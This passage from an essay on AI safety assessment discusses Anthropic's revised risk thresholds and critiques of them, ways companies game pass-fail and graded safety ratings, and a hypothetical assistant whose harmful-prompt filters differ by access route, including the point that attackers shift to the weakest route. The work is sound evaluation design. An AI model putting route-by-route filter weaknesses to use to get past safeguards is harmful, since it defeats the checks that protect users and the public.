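Anthropic described the change in the system card as a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its earlier arguments that models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of updates that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". A reasonable argument for the change is that almost any good reference tool helps a scientist "significantly" in some sense, and a company can't use a threshold that every capable model crosses to tell when the danger has changed.

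Zvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that calling it a clarification was wrong. He argued that a shortage of world-leading experts is only one of many barriers. A well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists, so a model that helped them overcome the other barriers could be dangerous without replacing a top specialist. He also doubted that a model must support the whole process to be dangerous.

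"Strictly" is slightly too strong, because the new wording includes weapons on the scale of COVID-19, while the old wording covered only far worse ones. But the new threshold is clearly more lenient about how much help counts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. Whether they would have met the old one depends on whether that uplift extends to weapons far worse than COVID-19. A reader who saw only "threshold not crossed" wouldn't know about this uncertainty.

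This wasn't the only change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of revisions with the company's reasons:

- In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It said that the relevant threats didn't depend on such people stealing a model. Eight days later, it announced that it had put the standard into effect.
- In February 2026, it separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.
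- In July 2026, it revised its threshold for AI that automates research. If overall progress is steady but would be far slower without AI, the threshold doesn't count as crossed. Anthropic said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to put into practice.

Not every revision loosened Anthropic's policy. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also publishes its changes, so others can criticise them. By contrast, SaferAI's researchers found that xAI had put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and dropped them from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

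In his commentary on the August report, Zvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending, and he wants companies to stick to a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless. A company that does this might delay a useful product over a badly worded rule, but outsiders can rely on its next rule.

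A company that changes its standard can keep most of that benefit by applying the old standard to any decision already under way and reporting later results against both standards for a year. Suppose the example company had responded to its original 1.6 expected incidents by no longer counting property damage as serious, and the total had fallen to 0.95. It could report 0.95 under the new definition and 1.6 under the old one, which would let buyers judge the change for themselves.

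Standards can also rise. Euro NCAP tightens its tests every few years and labels each rating with its year. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mainly because the tests had become stricter and its design was old, but it was still legal to sell.

### How people game each form

Both forms invite gaming, and each kind leaves traces that an assessor can look for.

| Form | How people game it | Sign | Check |
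|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | Nudging an estimate across the line | Many results just inside the line and few just outside | Have someone else retest the narrow passes |
| Pass-fail | Defining a route out of scope | Users or incidents on a route that the report doesn't list | Compare the scope with traffic and customer records |
| Pass-fail | Repeating a test until it passes | No record of earlier attempts | Require companies to register each test before it starts |
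| Pass-fail | Rewording the line | A new definition shortly before a decision | Report the result under both versions |
| Graded | Collecting easy points first | The score rises but the residual risk doesn't | List which criteria changed |
| Graded | Preparing only for the published test | Results drop when the assessor varies the test | Keep part of the test secret |
| Graded | Scoring oneself generously | A large drop when an outsider repeats the scoring | Choose companies at random for outside checks |
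| Graded | Inflating everyone's grades | Nearly every product gets the top grade | Publish the scores behind the grades |

Bunching is the easiest sign to test for if an assessor has many results. In New York, a restaurant with 13 violation points gets an A and one with 14 gets a B, and scores bunch just on the A side of that line. Suppose a regulator has audits of 200 AI systems with a limit of 1.0, and finds 30 estimates between 0.9 and 1.0 but only 6 between 1.0 and 1.1. If a result near the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, 30 or more of these 36 would fall below it less than once in 20,000 times.

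That still doesn't prove cheating, because companies may have worked until they passed and then stopped, as a pass line encourages them to do. Retesting the 30 systems can separate the two explanations. Most should stay below 1.0 if the improvements were real, but many will come out above it if someone nudged the estimates down.

SaferAI's scores show how a company could easily raise its total without adding any safeguards. A company with the median score in every group would score about 18% overall. If it raised its governance score from 20% to 75%, the level it would reach by copying the best provision from each rival, its total would rise to about 32%, close to Anthropic's. It could do this by writing new policies and appointing people. Good governance probably makes a company safer over time, but an assessor should credit it separately from measures that stop harm today.

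Carmakers have shown how companies can prepare for a published test. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American testing body, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Many manufacturers strengthened their cars and earned good ratings. In 2016, the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating on that side too. An AI developer could similarly train its filter on a public set of harmful prompts, so the assessor should keep some prompts private.

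Scope is harder to check because a report doesn't show what it leaves out. The US Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a security score of 98 for a campus-wide system that didn't exist, instead of scoring the systems it used for defence work. The university settled for $875,000 in 2025. A route can also be left out by accident, as with the contractor traffic that Anthropic's filters didn't cover. The check is the same in both cases.

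### Combining a floor, a limit and a published estimate

A scheme can combine pass-fail and graded verdicts. Since 2009, Euro NCAP has required a minimum result in each of four areas for every star level, so excellent protection for adults can't make up for poor protection for children. An AI scheme could similarly set a minimum for each route, limit the total and publish the estimate.

The table tests this on five versions of the example assistant. The floor requires every route to have a filter that stops at least 90% of harmful attempts, and the limit is still 1.0. A quarter of the attempts blocked on the other two routes move to the contractor platform. The table leaves out the filter outages to keep the comparison simple.

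| Version | Expected incidents a year | Risk removed | Limit of 1.0 | 90% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 10 | 0% | Fail | Fail |
| Original, with the contractor platform unfiltered | 3.7 | 63% | Fail | Fail |
| After the fix | 0.91 | 91% | Pass | Pass |
| 99% filters on the other routes, 80% on the contractor platform | 0.74 | 93% | Pass | Fail |
| 99% filters on every route | 0.12 | 99% | Pass | Pass |

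With a pass-fail verdict alone, the version after the fix and the one with 99% filters everywhere would get the same result, even though one is more than seven times as risky as the other. The percentage estimates distinguish them but don't show which versions are good enough. Publishing the verdicts and the estimates together solves both problems.

The floor makes the version with an 80% filter fail, even though its estimated risk is lower than that of the fixed version, which passes. The floor is there because the estimate depends on a guess about how many people switch routes. If more than about 44% of blocked attempts moved to another route, the fixed version would be safer. If the scheme granted an exception from the floor, buyers could see from the published estimate what risk they were accepting.

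Another design gives companies two ways to pass. In Camboni and Carnehl's model of tests that reward both what people achieve and what they put in, the best pass-fail test has a high bar for results and a lower one for people who have also put in enough. For the assistant, the company could pass with a residual risk of 0.7 or less, or with 1.0 or less if skilled people had attacked every filter. At 0.94, with no such testing on its contractor platform, it would have to do the tests or reduce the risk to 0.7 or less.

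This gives companies with narrow margins a reason to test more. But unlike an exam mark, a residual risk is only an estimate, and weak testing tends to make it look lower. A company could clear the high bar because it had tested too little. The scheme should therefore require some skilled testing from every company, and more from those near the line.

How much to publish depends partly on whether the scheme is voluntary. Some certifiers publish exact results for products that pass but report only that the others failed. This protects weak applicants from embarrassment and may persuade more of them to apply, but buyers can't tell a product that narrowly failed from one that failed badly. In a compulsory scheme, companies can't opt out, so the regulator has less reason to withhold failing scores.

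Publishing a figure for each route could also help attackers choose the weakest one. After the fix, the filters on the developer interface and the contractor platform each miss 10% of attempts, twice the rate of the filter on the public chat. The company could publish the total, its range and whether every route meets the floor, and give the figures for each route only to the auditor and to buyers who agree to keep them confidential. Attackers would then know that no route is open, but not which filters are weakest.
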